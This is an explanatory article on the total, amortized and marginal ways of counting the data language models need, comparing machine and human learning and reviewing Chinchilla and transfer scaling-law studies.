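# Marginal adaptation cost and amortized pretraining cost in judging how efficiently AI learns

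## What are the three ways of counting the data a language model needs?

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A person who can recognize a giraffe after seeing one picture is more sample-efficient at that task than a program that needs a thousand labelled photographs. The measure is harder to apply to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they learn in two steps that use very different amounts of data. The developer first trains the model on trillions of words. After that, the model can often learn to do something new from a handful of examples. Whether it counts as a slow or fast learner depends on whether one counts all of the trillions of words toward the new task, leaves them out, or divides them among everything the model can do.

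How the data is counted affects judgements of risk. Sceptics who count all the pretraining data towards each skill infer that dangerous general agents, AI systems able to act on their own across many fields, are far off. Their critics exclude that data and reply that an existing model needs only a handful of examples to learn a new skill.

### How a language model learns

A token is the unit of text a model processes, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. It averages about three quarters of an English word, so 10,000 tokens make roughly 7,500 words.

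Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The training software gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Over trillions of these adjustments, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and much else that helps with prediction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes pretraining runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

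Post-training is all the training a developer does between pretraining a model and releasing it. It includes training the model to imitate expert demonstrations, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted to make the behaviour that scored well more likely. Post-training takes less computation than pretraining but much more human labour.

Adaptation means getting a trained model to do something new, and there are two main ways to do it. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its radiology reports, for example. In-context learning puts instructions or worked examples in the model's input and leaves the weights unchanged, so the effect lasts only while that input is present. For instance, a user might enter ten English sentences with their French translations and an eleventh without one,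 and the model would continue the pattern by translating the eleventh.

### The three counts

P is the number of tokens in the pretraining data, a is the number of tokens needed to teach the pretrained model one new skill, and K is the number of skills the model serves. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 30 trillion tokens. This is realistic, since *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that a model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Suppose also that an insurance firm supplies 10,000 tokens of old letters so the model can draft letters in its house style, and that the model serves 10,000 skills in all.

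| Count | Formula | Tokens in the example | Time to read them aged-old style, at 300 words a minute without a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | P + a | 30,000,000,010,000 | about 140,000 years |
| Amortized | P/K + a | 3,000,010,000 | about 14 years |
| Marginal | a | 10,000 | 25 minutes |

The total count is three billion times the marginal count, and the amortized count is 300,000 times the marginal count.

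It also depends heavily on K, and nobody has a list of a model's skills. Translating from Spanish and translating from French, for example, could count as one skill or two. If K is 100, the letters' share of pretraining is 300 billion tokens. K would have to be three billion for that share to fall to the 10,000 tokens that the firm supplied. Some people therefore divide by uses or by running copies, which are easier to count and far more numerous than skills.

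One way to check each method of counting is to add up its results for all 10,000 skills. The total counts sum to 300,000 trillion tokens because they include the same pretraining corpus 10,000 times. The marginal counts sum to 100 million tokens because they leave out pretraining. Only the amortized counts sum to the amount of data the developer and its customers gathered, which is 30 trillion plus 100 million tokens.

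Post-training data doesn't fit neatly under one symbol. Demonstrations that improve the model generally belong in P, while those the developer bought to teach one skill belong in a. A model may learn to use spreadsheets from three examples because its developer paid for thousands of spreadsheet exercises the year before, and a marginal count that starts at release leaves those exercises out.

### Three questions behind the counts

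People who quote different counts are often answering different questions. One question is how much a learning algorithm gets out of its data when it starts from scratch, and answering it requires counting the pretraining data. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, criticized the leading benchmarks for ranking models without regard to how much text each had trained on. A high score might then reflect a better design or just a bigger corpus. Linzen allowed that such a ranking could still be useful to an engineer who wants to plug a finished model into a larger system.

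Counting all the pretraining data (P) toward a single skill makes the algorithm look worse than it is, because the model learned everything else it can do from the same text. A proper test would compare all the data with all the skills.

The marginal count is the right one for judging how fast the finished model learns. *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (2019) called for tests that reward a model for adapting to new tasks with little experience. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives a related formal measure, in bits. It defines the complexity of a task T at performance δ, written C(T_δ), as the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on the task. C(T_δ | θ) is the shortest length when the program can also use a model's weights, θ, without counting them toward its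 length. The difference between the two is the information that the model contains about the task.

Nobody can compute these shortest lengths exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure working programs they build, which gives an upper limit. A program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance on some of their tasks. But they measure only the finished program, not the procedure that found it. If a developer needs a large dataset to find a short program, the length in bits will make the model seem more sample-efficient than it is.

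The amortized count, preferably in money, is the one to use for what a skill costs its developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and no developer expects to recover that cost from a single skill.

### Data, computation and money

Tokens, computation and dollars do not convert into one another at a fixed rate. A larger model does more arithmetic on every token, so two developers can train on the same corpus and spend very different amounts. A program that learns a board game by playing against itself needs no outside data but a great deal of computation. Data has no common unit either. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) counts words or tokens for language, images for vision and timesteps for games, and states that direct comparisons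 work only within one domain.

Data also differs from the other two in that reading does not use it up. A developer can train next year's model on this year's corpus, or run one model over the same pages several times. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, going through Wikipedia 3.4 times but through less than half of the largest source, a filtered crawl of the web. The paper's breakdown implies about 240 billion distinct tokens. Dividing P by K is therefore a real division when P is a bill for chips and electricity, but a bookkeeping convention when P is text, since every skill can draw on the whole corpus without leaving less for the others.

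### What the GPT-3 paper conceded and claimed

The same paper contains the figures needed for all three counts. Before GPT-3, a language model typically had to be fine-tuned on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples to perform well on a task. Brown and colleagues instead put examples into the input, typically 10 to 100, which was as many as fitted within GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. In the symbols above, a was at most about 2,000 tokens and P was 300 billion, a ratio of roughly 150 million to one.

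In its limitations section, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" acknowledges GPT-3's "poor sample efficiency during pre-training" and notes that the model trains on far more text than a person meets in a lifetime. It also describes the model as a step towards "test-time sample efficiency closer to that of humans", where test time is when someone uses the finished model. The paper is therefore critical of the total count and hopeful about the marginal count, and it does not treat them as competing measures.

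Brown and colleagues also doubted whether the marginal count measures learning. The examples in the input might teach GPT-3 a new task, or they might only help it recognise one it had learned in pretraining. They thought this varied by task. Using a made-up word after seeing its definition looked like new learning, while translation plainly had to come from pretraining. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples and 71.2% with them, which shows how much can be in place beforehand. If most of a skill is already in the weights, a small marginal count shows that the skill was easy to call up, but it is weak evidence of how fast the model would learn something foreign to its training data.

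The paper gives less support for the amortized count. In a section on energy use, Brown and colleagues suggest considering how training resources are "amortized over the lifetime of a model", which people will use for many purposes. Their figures there are for computation and energy. Training GPT-3 took several thousand petaflop/s-days (one such unit is a day's work at a million billion operations a second), while generating 100 pages of text takes about 0.4 kilowatt-hours. They did not divide the training text by a number of skills. Doing so extends their idea from energy to data, although training uses up energy and leaves the data available for reuse.

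### Kokotajlo's comparison with a human reader

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised the ambiguity in a question on an internet forum, *Is GPT-3 already sample efficient* (2021). He saw a tension between the common beliefs that neural networks need far more data than people and that they need less as they get larger, so he asked how many times GPT-3 had to see a fact before learning it. One commenter proposed separating total from marginal efficiency. GPT-3 needed over a thousand times as much text as a person could take in during a lifetime, but after that it could learn a new text task about as easily as a person can.

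Kokotajlo found this helpful but objected to the human side of the comparison. By a rough estimate, someone who reads 500 tokens a minute for ten hours a week reads about 300 million tokens in twenty years. But a twenty-year-old has also listened and looked, so Kokotajlo's revised table included what they had heard and seen.

| | GPT-3 | Person aged 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 300 billion tokens | 300 million tokens |
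| Speech | none | 150 million tokens |
| Video | none | 10^17 pixels, or 10^16 after a correction |
| Learning a new fact | one or two readings | one or two readings |

Kokotajlo wrote that people were probably more sample-efficient than GPT-3, but that even this was not clear from these figures. Kokotajlo added that the reasoning was too shaky to rely on.

The speech makes little difference, cutting GPT-3's excess only from a thousandfold to about 670-fold. The comparison depends almost entirely on the pixels, which are not equivalent to tokens. The correction in the table came from a commenter who pointed out that the retina compresses visual input before passing it on, to about ten million bits a second by one estimate. Linzen had considered the general argument a year earlier and doubted that any plausible amount of non-linguistic experience could make up for the gap in words, but wanted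 experiments to settle it.

Another commenter objected that the table credits people for varied data but not for varied abilities, such as walking, handling objects and dealing with one another. The commenter argued that humans come out ahead whether the comparison covers only text or all data and abilities. Kokotajlo replied that nobody knew how well a brain-sized network would do if trained on a human's range of experience, because nobody had tried it, and that a person raised on text alone would also be poor at everything else. This reply leaves open the possibility that such a network would match a person, but it is not evidence that it would.

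The bottom row is also weak. When Kokotajlo asked GPT-3 about people known in a small online community, it recognised many of them, but a web search returned about ten thousand hits for many of the names. Kokotajlo guessed that the training data mentioned each person a hundred or a thousand times, which is far more than once or twice.

Another reply in the same discussion used the video game Pac-Man as an example. A person gets good at it in about ten games, while a program that starts from nothing needs vastly more. But the person already has years of practice at seeing, steering and avoiding things, and nobody can isolate how much that practice helps them learn in ten games. The usual comparison is therefore between the person's marginal count, the ten games, and the program's total count.

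## How large is the gap with human learning under each count?

Driving is a better-known version of the Pac-Man comparison. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while self-driving companies draw on many millions of miles of driving. This compares the teenager's marginal count, which leaves out sixteen years of seeing, moving and riding in cars, with the machine's total count. A fair comparison uses the same count for both, and the gap is very different under the total count than under the marginal one.

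### Learning to drive

Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by September 2026, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026). A person who practices for 20 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour drives 600 miles, so the mismatched comparison gives a ratio of about 450,000 to 1.

The ratio is much smaller on total counts. A sixteen-year-old has been awake for roughly 93,000 hours, and Waymo's miles come to about 9 million hours at the same speed, about 100 times as many. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also mentions tens of billions of simulated miles, and counting 20 billion of those would raise the ratio to about 7,000. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts the gap at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 or more, even with the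 sixteen years included. Counting simulation or Tesla's much larger fleet can produce that figure, but Waymo's road miles alone are too few.

Mileage is also a poor measure of how much practice the system needed, because Waymo's software could already drive when it covered those 271 million miles. It drives to a higher standard than the teenager, too. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is about a third of the human one, which a teenager with 20 hours' practice does not match. Machines need far less data to reach a much lower standard. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* reports that an early model from the London company Wayve could drive around the block after training on less than 40 hours of driving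 data.

The marginal count starts with a model that can already drive. Wayve took a model that could drive in Britain and trained it on 500 hours of American driving data, collected over eight weeks. UKTN's *Wayve's AI driving model successfully adapts to US behaviours* (2025) reported that the model then did as well as it had in the British tests, though Autonomous Vehicle International wrote only that it was "approaching" that level. If a British driver who hires a car in Boston needs ten hours to adjust, the gap is a factor of 50. Wayve later reported, in *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025), that one model had driven in 90 cities without retraining. These are Wayve's own results on its own tests, but they suggest a marginal gap far below 450,000.

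The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that the usual driving comparison is unfair but argues that a fairer one still shows a gap. Byrnes imagines giving a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, followed by 30 hours in a real car. Byrnes argues that no known algorithm could learn to drive that way, because if one could, somebody would have used it, as it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

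Byrnes was replying to Samuel Knoche, whose essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) appeared on the forum LessWrong. Knoche attributes much of the driving gap to the size of the computer in the car. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each, while the brain has thousands of times as many synapses, the connections between its cells. Knoche gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing program, EfficientZero V2, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

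That guess rests on results from video games. EfficientZero V2 learns to predict how a game will respond and uses those predictions to plan its moves. Starting from nothing, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play. Those two hours are its total count, while the people it was compared with already had years of experience. But it did very badly in games where rewards are rare and the player has to explore. In *Private Eye* it scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for people.

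Byrnes also objects that the two-hour figure leaves out rehearsal. Programs of this kind rehearse many imagined or replayed moves for each real one, and Byrnes would count those as experience. A person replaying a chess game in their head pays little attention to anything else, so for people rehearsal replaces incoming data instead of adding to it. Someone with few real examples and plenty of computing power can reasonably ignore rehearsal, but anyone comparing how brains and programs learn should probably count it.

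On driving itself, Byrnes has the stronger argument. The 60% is a guess about a system nobody has built, and Knoche concedes that some algorithmic ideas are still missing. But the argument shows only that no such algorithm is in use today, not how far away one is.

### Words heard and read

Language is easier to count. Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, and compares this with tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for the leading models. Patel calls the difference close to a million-fold, which is true only near the top of that range. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are 180,000 times the human total.

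The number of words people take in also varies. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) estimated that a five-year-old has heard between 6 million and 60 million words, and that the total by age 20 is between 30 million and, for a keen reader, about 400 million. He put the gap at 1,000 to 100,000 times, using models trained on up to a few trillion tokens. Qwen3's corpus is about 27 trillion words, which is nearly 70,000 times the keen reader's total and 4.5 million times the lowest estimate for a five-year-old. The gap has widened since 2023 because developers now use more text.

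The amortized count narrows the gap because a model's pretraining total covers more skills than a person's total does. A model can draft contracts, write in dozens of programming languages and translate between languages that few people speak. To match a person on this count, though, Qwen3 would need 180,000 times as many skills.

Comparing people and models on equal amounts of data avoids the problem of counting skills. Frank observed that even a child who hears very little speech at home can learn the rules of a new board game at school. Language models trained on a human-sized amount of text produced, at best, incoherent text and could not learn from examples in their input. Frank warned that children usually get simpler tests than models do, and more help from the tester, so part of the difference may come from the testing. Testing is unlikely to explain all of the difference, since adults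 pass most of the tests that researchers set for language models. The equivalent marginal comparison would give a person and an already trained model the same new material.

### What the senses add

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that a four-year-old has received more data than the largest language models. He was still making this argument in 2026, The Next Web reported in *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. In 2024, he multiplied two million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second each and 16,000 waking hours. The result is about 1,150 terabytes, 57 times the 20 terabytes of text in a corpus of ten trillion tokens.

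Knoche extended the estimate to age 12 and corrected several of its assumptions. Measurements on guinea pig retinas suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits a second, not 10 bytes. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene, and text corpora have grown.

| By age 12 | LeCun's assumptions | Knoche's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Signal per optic nerve fibre | 80 bits a second | 10 bits a second |
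| Gain from having a second eye | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| Visual data | 3,450 terabytes | 300 terabytes |
| Text corpus | 20 terabytes | 80 terabytes |
| Visual data divided by text | about 170 | about 4 |

The last figure rises to about 15 if we count only the text's information content, roughly four bits a token. Knoche prefers this figure, but it overstates how much information the child receives relative to the text. It removes the redundancy from the text but leaves much of it in the visual data, such as repeated views of the same bedroom wall, from which a child learns little.

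Even at the lower figure, the child has more data than the model, which reverses the comparison. But the result depends almost entirely on the choice of unit. Patel puts a person's whole sensory intake at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, without showing the calculation. At four bits a token, Knoche's visual data alone would come to 600 trillion tokens, thousands of times Patel's estimate for the same childhood.

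Both Patel and Byrnes reply that people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that need the missing sense. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in well under 200 million tokens of language. Byrnes recalls a calculation that vision supplies over 99% of sensory data, but warns that it is controversial. If that share is right, a person born blind receives at most a seventh as much information as the corpus in Knoche's table contains, so the model again receives more data than the person. Knoche instead guesses that the other senses together might supply as much data as vision, in which case the blind person would receive far more than the model.

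The reply is a strong argument against the idea that the volume of sensory data makes people clever, but a weaker one against the idea that people need some contact with the physical world. A blind child still learns about space and objects by touch and movement, and can act on objects to find out what happens, which a model reading text cannot do. Byrnes also argues that anyone who counts what people see as training data should count the images in current models' training data too.

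### Evolution as pretraining

Another defence of the models is that evolution did our pretraining. Hundreds of millions of years of selection have shaped the brain a baby is born with, whereas a new network starts with random weights.

The genome is too small for evolution to have set the strength of each connection in the brain individually, as pretraining sets each weight. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, or two bits, so it holds about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes would need a full byte per base pair, so the correction helps Patel's case.) By Knoche's estimate the brain has about 150 trillion synapses, which is 25,000 for every bit of genome, even if the whole genome described only the brain.

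Evolution could still have supplied something compact and valuable. Frank mentions innate "core knowledge" of objects and agents, or a brain layout that makes such knowledge quick to acquire. Patel suggests learning rules, which determine how connections change with experience, and goals, which determine what the brain finds rewarding. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone gives more weight to the goals. Knoche thinks the best evidence for this comes from programs rewarded for finding something new. One of them, Agent57, beat the standard human score on all 57 games of an Atari test set, including games where earlier programs had failed because points were so rare. A curiosity reward takes little code, so a genome could hold something like it. But Agent57's high final score doesn't show that it learned from little data. Knoche doubts that the brain's learning rule is better than the one developers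 already use. Byrnes, according to Knoche, expects the main difference to be a learning method nobody has yet discovered.

Patel has another answer, which doesn't depend on the genome. Even if evolution is a fair counterpart to the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, it doesn't explain why developers still buy so much expert data for each skill afterwards.

Experimenters can measure how much prior knowledge helps a person. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a monster, collects a key and reaches a door. They then redrew it to hide familiar cues without changing its underlying structure or shortest route. For each version, they recruited 120 new players and told them nothing about the goal.

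| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for monsters | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Platforms and ladders that all look different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks everywhere, hiding the objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
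| All object cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

With every object cue hidden, players wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. So many gave up that the experimenters more than doubled the pay. The players who stayed were probably more persistent, so the true slowdown may be larger than elevenfold.

Dubey and colleagues also tested a learning program, on a smaller game that it could manage. People needed about 3,000 key presses to finish the normal version and about 6,500 when the objects were disguised. The program needed around 4 million for each version, because it had no prior expectations about the objects. Disguising them therefore cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. Even if people had slowed down elevenfold on this game, their advantage would still have been more than 100-fold. Part of that remaining advantage also comes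 from prior knowledge, because the players still knew how arrow keys work and that things fall.

The experiment shows that a person's marginal count is small in large part because of what they already know. It can't show where that knowledge came from, because the players were adults and had learned some of it during their lives, such as the idea that a key opens a door. The result is a good reason to count a person's childhood experience, but only weak support for counting evolution.

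### Would a larger model close the gap?

Larger models need less data to reach the same performance, and brains are very large. Patel compares the brain's about 100 trillion synapses with a rough figure of 5 trillion parameters for a leading model. If size explains human efficiency, developers could in principle gain the same advantage by building larger models.

A standard formula puts a limit on this. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted it in 2022 to over 400 training runs, in work best known by the name of its main model, Chinchilla:

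L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants the researchers fit to the data. The second term is the penalty for a small model, and the third the penalty for too little data.

The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. A compute-optimal model splits a fixed budget between size and data so as to get the lowest loss. At that point, making the model 1% larger and the corpus 1% smaller gains nothing. The first change cuts the size penalty by α%, and the second raises the data penalty by β%, so the two must balance:

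α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

The size penalty therefore equals β/α times the data penalty, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) · B/D^β. With unlimited parameters the size penalty vanishes. The data penalty can then grow to fill the space it leaves, with no change in the loss. If D′ is the smaller corpus that now suffices:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β

D′ = D · (1 + β/α)^(−1/β)

The saving depends only on the exponents α and β, since A, B and E cancel. Hoffmann's values, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, cut the data needed by a factor of 8.5. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give a factor of 7.1. The penalties for limited model size and limited data are about equal at the optimum, so removing the first lets the second double without changing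 the loss. With an exponent of about a third, doubling the data penalty means cutting the data by a factor of about two cubed, or eight.

Patel quotes a roughly tenfold saving and concludes that people must be on a different curve. But the calculation assumes a compute-optimal starting point, around 20 training tokens per parameter, and most developers now train on much more data than that. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so developers can save money by making a model smaller and training it on more text to compensate. Meta's Llama 3-70B had 214 tokens per parameter, according to a table by the research group Epoch AI, whose *Open-weight models* page reports that the ratio in openly released models has grown about threefold a year since 2022.

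For such a model the size penalty is larger than the data penalty, so removing it allows a bigger cut in training data. The data needed falls by a factor of one plus the ratio of the size penalty to the data penalty, all raised to the power 1/β. For Llama 3-70B, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the corrected constants give penalties of about 0.081 and 0.032. The resulting factor is 33, which would reduce the 15 trillion tokens to about 460 billion. This is still some 2,300 times Patel's 200 million, but part of the total count reflects a wish to reduce the compute needed per answer, rather than a need for data.

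The formula may be less reliable for an infinitely large model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed its advice on how to split a compute budget between model size and data, but a very large model trained on little data is far from that split. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta found in *Skaling* (2026) that the formula's errors are largest for such models, because it treats size and data as independent. They improved the fit by raising the sum of the two penalties to a power. Two models with the same sum still have the same loss, so the formula for the saving stays the same. With their constants, the saving is between about 3 and 9 times, compared with 4 to 14 times when the original formula is refitted to the same runs.

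In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's figure for a human upbringing, and put no limit on computation. With standard methods, larger models eventually got worse because they overfitted, learning quirks of the sample that don't hold elsewhere. Much stronger safeguards against overfitting fixed this. Pooling the predictions of several models helped further, and the researchers estimate that the full combination needs 5.17 times less data than the best standard method. That standard method already used oversized models and repeated the text, so some of this gain is probably additional to the saving from size.

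All these savings are measured at a fixed loss, and we have no comparable figure for people. Knoche points out that language models were already better than people at predicting the next token in 2022. People reach adult competence without learning to predict text that well, so matching a model's loss may take far more data than matching a person's abilities.

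## How much does pretraining reduce the data needed for the next skill?

A developer who wants a model to write Python usually starts with one already trained on a lot of English text, and some of what it learned carries over. The larger P is, the smaller a should be, and two formulas quantify this relation. One expresses the value of pretraining as an amount of task data. The other separates the part of a new task's difficulty that pretraining can remove from the rest. Both are based on models that are very small by today's standards, so it matters whether later studies support them.

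### Pretraining measured in task data

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) compared three groups of models on Python code. The first group was trained on Python from scratch. The other two were pretrained before being trained on Python, one on 24 billion characters of web pages, books and Wikipedia, and the other on an equal mix of such text and code in other programming languages. The study varied both model size and the amount of data by a factor of about 10,000, and measured the loss on held-out Python code.

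They then worked out how much more Python a model without pretraining would need to reach the same loss, which is called the effective data transferred. In one case, they pretrained a model with 40 million parameters, then trained it on 300,000 characters of Python. The pretraining was equivalent to roughly 1,000 times that much Python, or 300 million characters.

Where task data is scarce, a simple formula fits the results:

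D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the amount of Python data used for fine-tuning, both measured in characters. N is the number of parameters. The constants α and β are unrelated to those in the Chinchilla formula.

| Pretraining data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code other than Python | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

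After pretraining on text, a model ten times larger has 10^0.38, or 2.4 times, as much effective data transferred. Ten times as much Python data multiplies it by only 10^0.18, or 1.5, so a tenfold larger model increases it about as much as a hundredfold more Python data. Because the effective data transferred grows much more slowly than the Python data, pretraining helps most when there are very few examples, and its share of the total effective data shrinks as examples are added.

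Hernandez and colleagues used the formula to estimate why a model as large as GPT-3 could learn from a few examples. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and 175 billion to the power 0.38 is about 19,000. Multiplying this by k gives about 360 million characters of Python when D_F is a single character, which is as close as the formula comes to no examples. Their own figure is 370 million, presumably because they used unrounded constants. Supplying 300 characters of examples, perhaps half a dozen lines, multiplies the figure by 300^0.18, or 2.8, so a marginal count of 300 characters would have the same effect as about a billion characters of Python.

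If the pretraining data includes other programming languages, the starting figure is 4.1 billion characters, and the 300 characters multiply it by 1.7. The total is about seven times what pretraining on text alone gives. The researchers had expected it to be more than ten times.

They rightly call these estimates "relatively speculative". The calculation extrapolates to a model two orders of magnitude larger than the largest they tested and a dataset five orders of magnitude smaller than their smallest. It also treats examples in the input as if they were fine-tuning data.

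Their check on the transfer itself is more reassuring. Web text contains some Python, which could have inflated the results, so they added about as much Python to the web text as it already seemed to replace. If the Python already in the text had explained the whole benefit, the effective data would have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold, and they concluded that most of the benefit came from the ordinary text.

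The formula has no term for the amount of pretraining, because Hernandez and colleagues did not vary it. It gives an exchange rate for one fixed *P*, so a developer cannot use it to tell whether a larger corpus would reduce *a* further.

### When pretraining gets in the way

The formula also holds only while task data is scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as at most a tenth of what a model needs to come within 1% of its best possible loss. With plentiful data, pretraining hurt the smallest models. Models with a million parameters did better when trained from scratch once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. Small pretrained models did not catch up with those trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times the data that should have been enough.

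The researchers called this ossification, the idea being that pretraining can fix the weights so firmly that they no longer adapt well to new information. The formula cannot describe it, since D_T would have to be negative. However, the researchers had not tuned their settings for fine-tuning, and they thought better settings might have prevented the problem.

Larger models show something similar when the new data is vast. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) compares two models with two billion parameters each. One was trained on many languages and then further on just one, while the other was trained only on that language. The multilingual model did better at first, but the single-language model overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The paper doesn't explain why.

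They also estimate that the computation needed to reach this crossover grows as N^1.65. Since computation is roughly proportional to model size times data (N × D), the data needed grows as N^0.65, so a tenfold larger model keeps its advantage from pretraining for about 4.5 times as many tokens. An insurance firm with 10,000 tokens of old letters is far below the crossover. Ossification hardly matters to someone teaching an existing model one more skill, though it does matter to a company building a separate Hindi model.

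More pretraining can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, even with ordinary amounts of fine-tuning data. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. The copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard tests than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before fine-tuning. A seven-billion-parameter model showed no such drop at up to 3 trillion tokens.

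In smaller experiments, Springer and colleagues added random noise to models' weights and found that the same amount did more damage to models that had trained longer. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes the longer-trained models as more prone both to learn new things and to forget old ones. This is nearly the opposite of ossification, although in both cases extra pretraining makes the model worse after fine-tuning.

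The term "ossification" has also spread to robotics, with a looser meaning. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports it in the company's one-billion-parameter robot models. Their error on an unseen task soon stopped falling as pretraining continued, while models with six and seven billion parameters kept improving. This seems more like a limit on the small models' capacity than harm from pretraining.

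### The transfer gap

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, varied the amount of pretraining, which Hernandez and colleagues had held fixed. Barnett's formula, borrowed from a study of image models, predicts the loss on the new task directly:

L = (A·p^−α + G)·f^−β + E

Here p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the number of tokens of task data, and E is the loss that would remain however much of both were added. As p grows, A·p^−α shrinks towards zero and leaves G, the transfer gap, which is the part of the task's difficulty that more pretraining data can't remove. Task data can still reduce it, because f^−β multiplies the whole bracket.

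Barnett used Pythia, a public series of models whose developers saved copies during training. Barnett took 15 copies of the 2.8-billion-parameter version, which had been trained on between 0.5 billion and 300 billion tokens, and fine-tuned each on ten amounts of data, from 10 to 1,100 tokens, from each of five datasets, for a total of 750 runs.

The table gives the fitted gap and exponent for each dataset. The last two columns are calculated from the fitted constants and describe the remaining loss, L − E, of the copy with the most pretraining.

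| Task data | Gap G | β | Increase in task data that halves the remaining loss | Most that unlimited further pretraining could remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.570 | 0.123 | 280 times | 2% |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 0.126 | 245 times | 7% |
| Enron company emails | 0.595 | 0.159 | 78 times | 18% |
| House cat genome | 0.548 | 0.228 | 21 times | 2% |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.166 | 0.059 | over 100,000 times | 20% |

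The encyclopedia consists of biographies from a fantasy world, which GPT-3.5 invented for the experiment so that no earlier text would contain them. The remaining loss is proportional to f^−0.123, so halving it requires f to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.123), or about 280. A developer with 1,000 tokens of biographies would need about 280,000. This factor is very sensitive to the exponent, β. Barnett's 95% interval for β runs from 0.096 to 0.151, which gives factors from about 1,400 down to 100. The central estimate of 280 is also an extrapolation, because the largest dataset in the experiment was only 110 times the smallest.

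More pretraining would barely help with this task. After 143,000 steps, the pretraining term has fallen to about 0.05, compared with a gap of 2.57, so removing the term entirely would lower the remaining loss by 2%.

The same constants show how P and a trade against each other. If two copies of the model reach the same loss, then

f₁/f₂ = [(A·p₁^−α + G) / (A·p₂^−α + G)]^(1/β)

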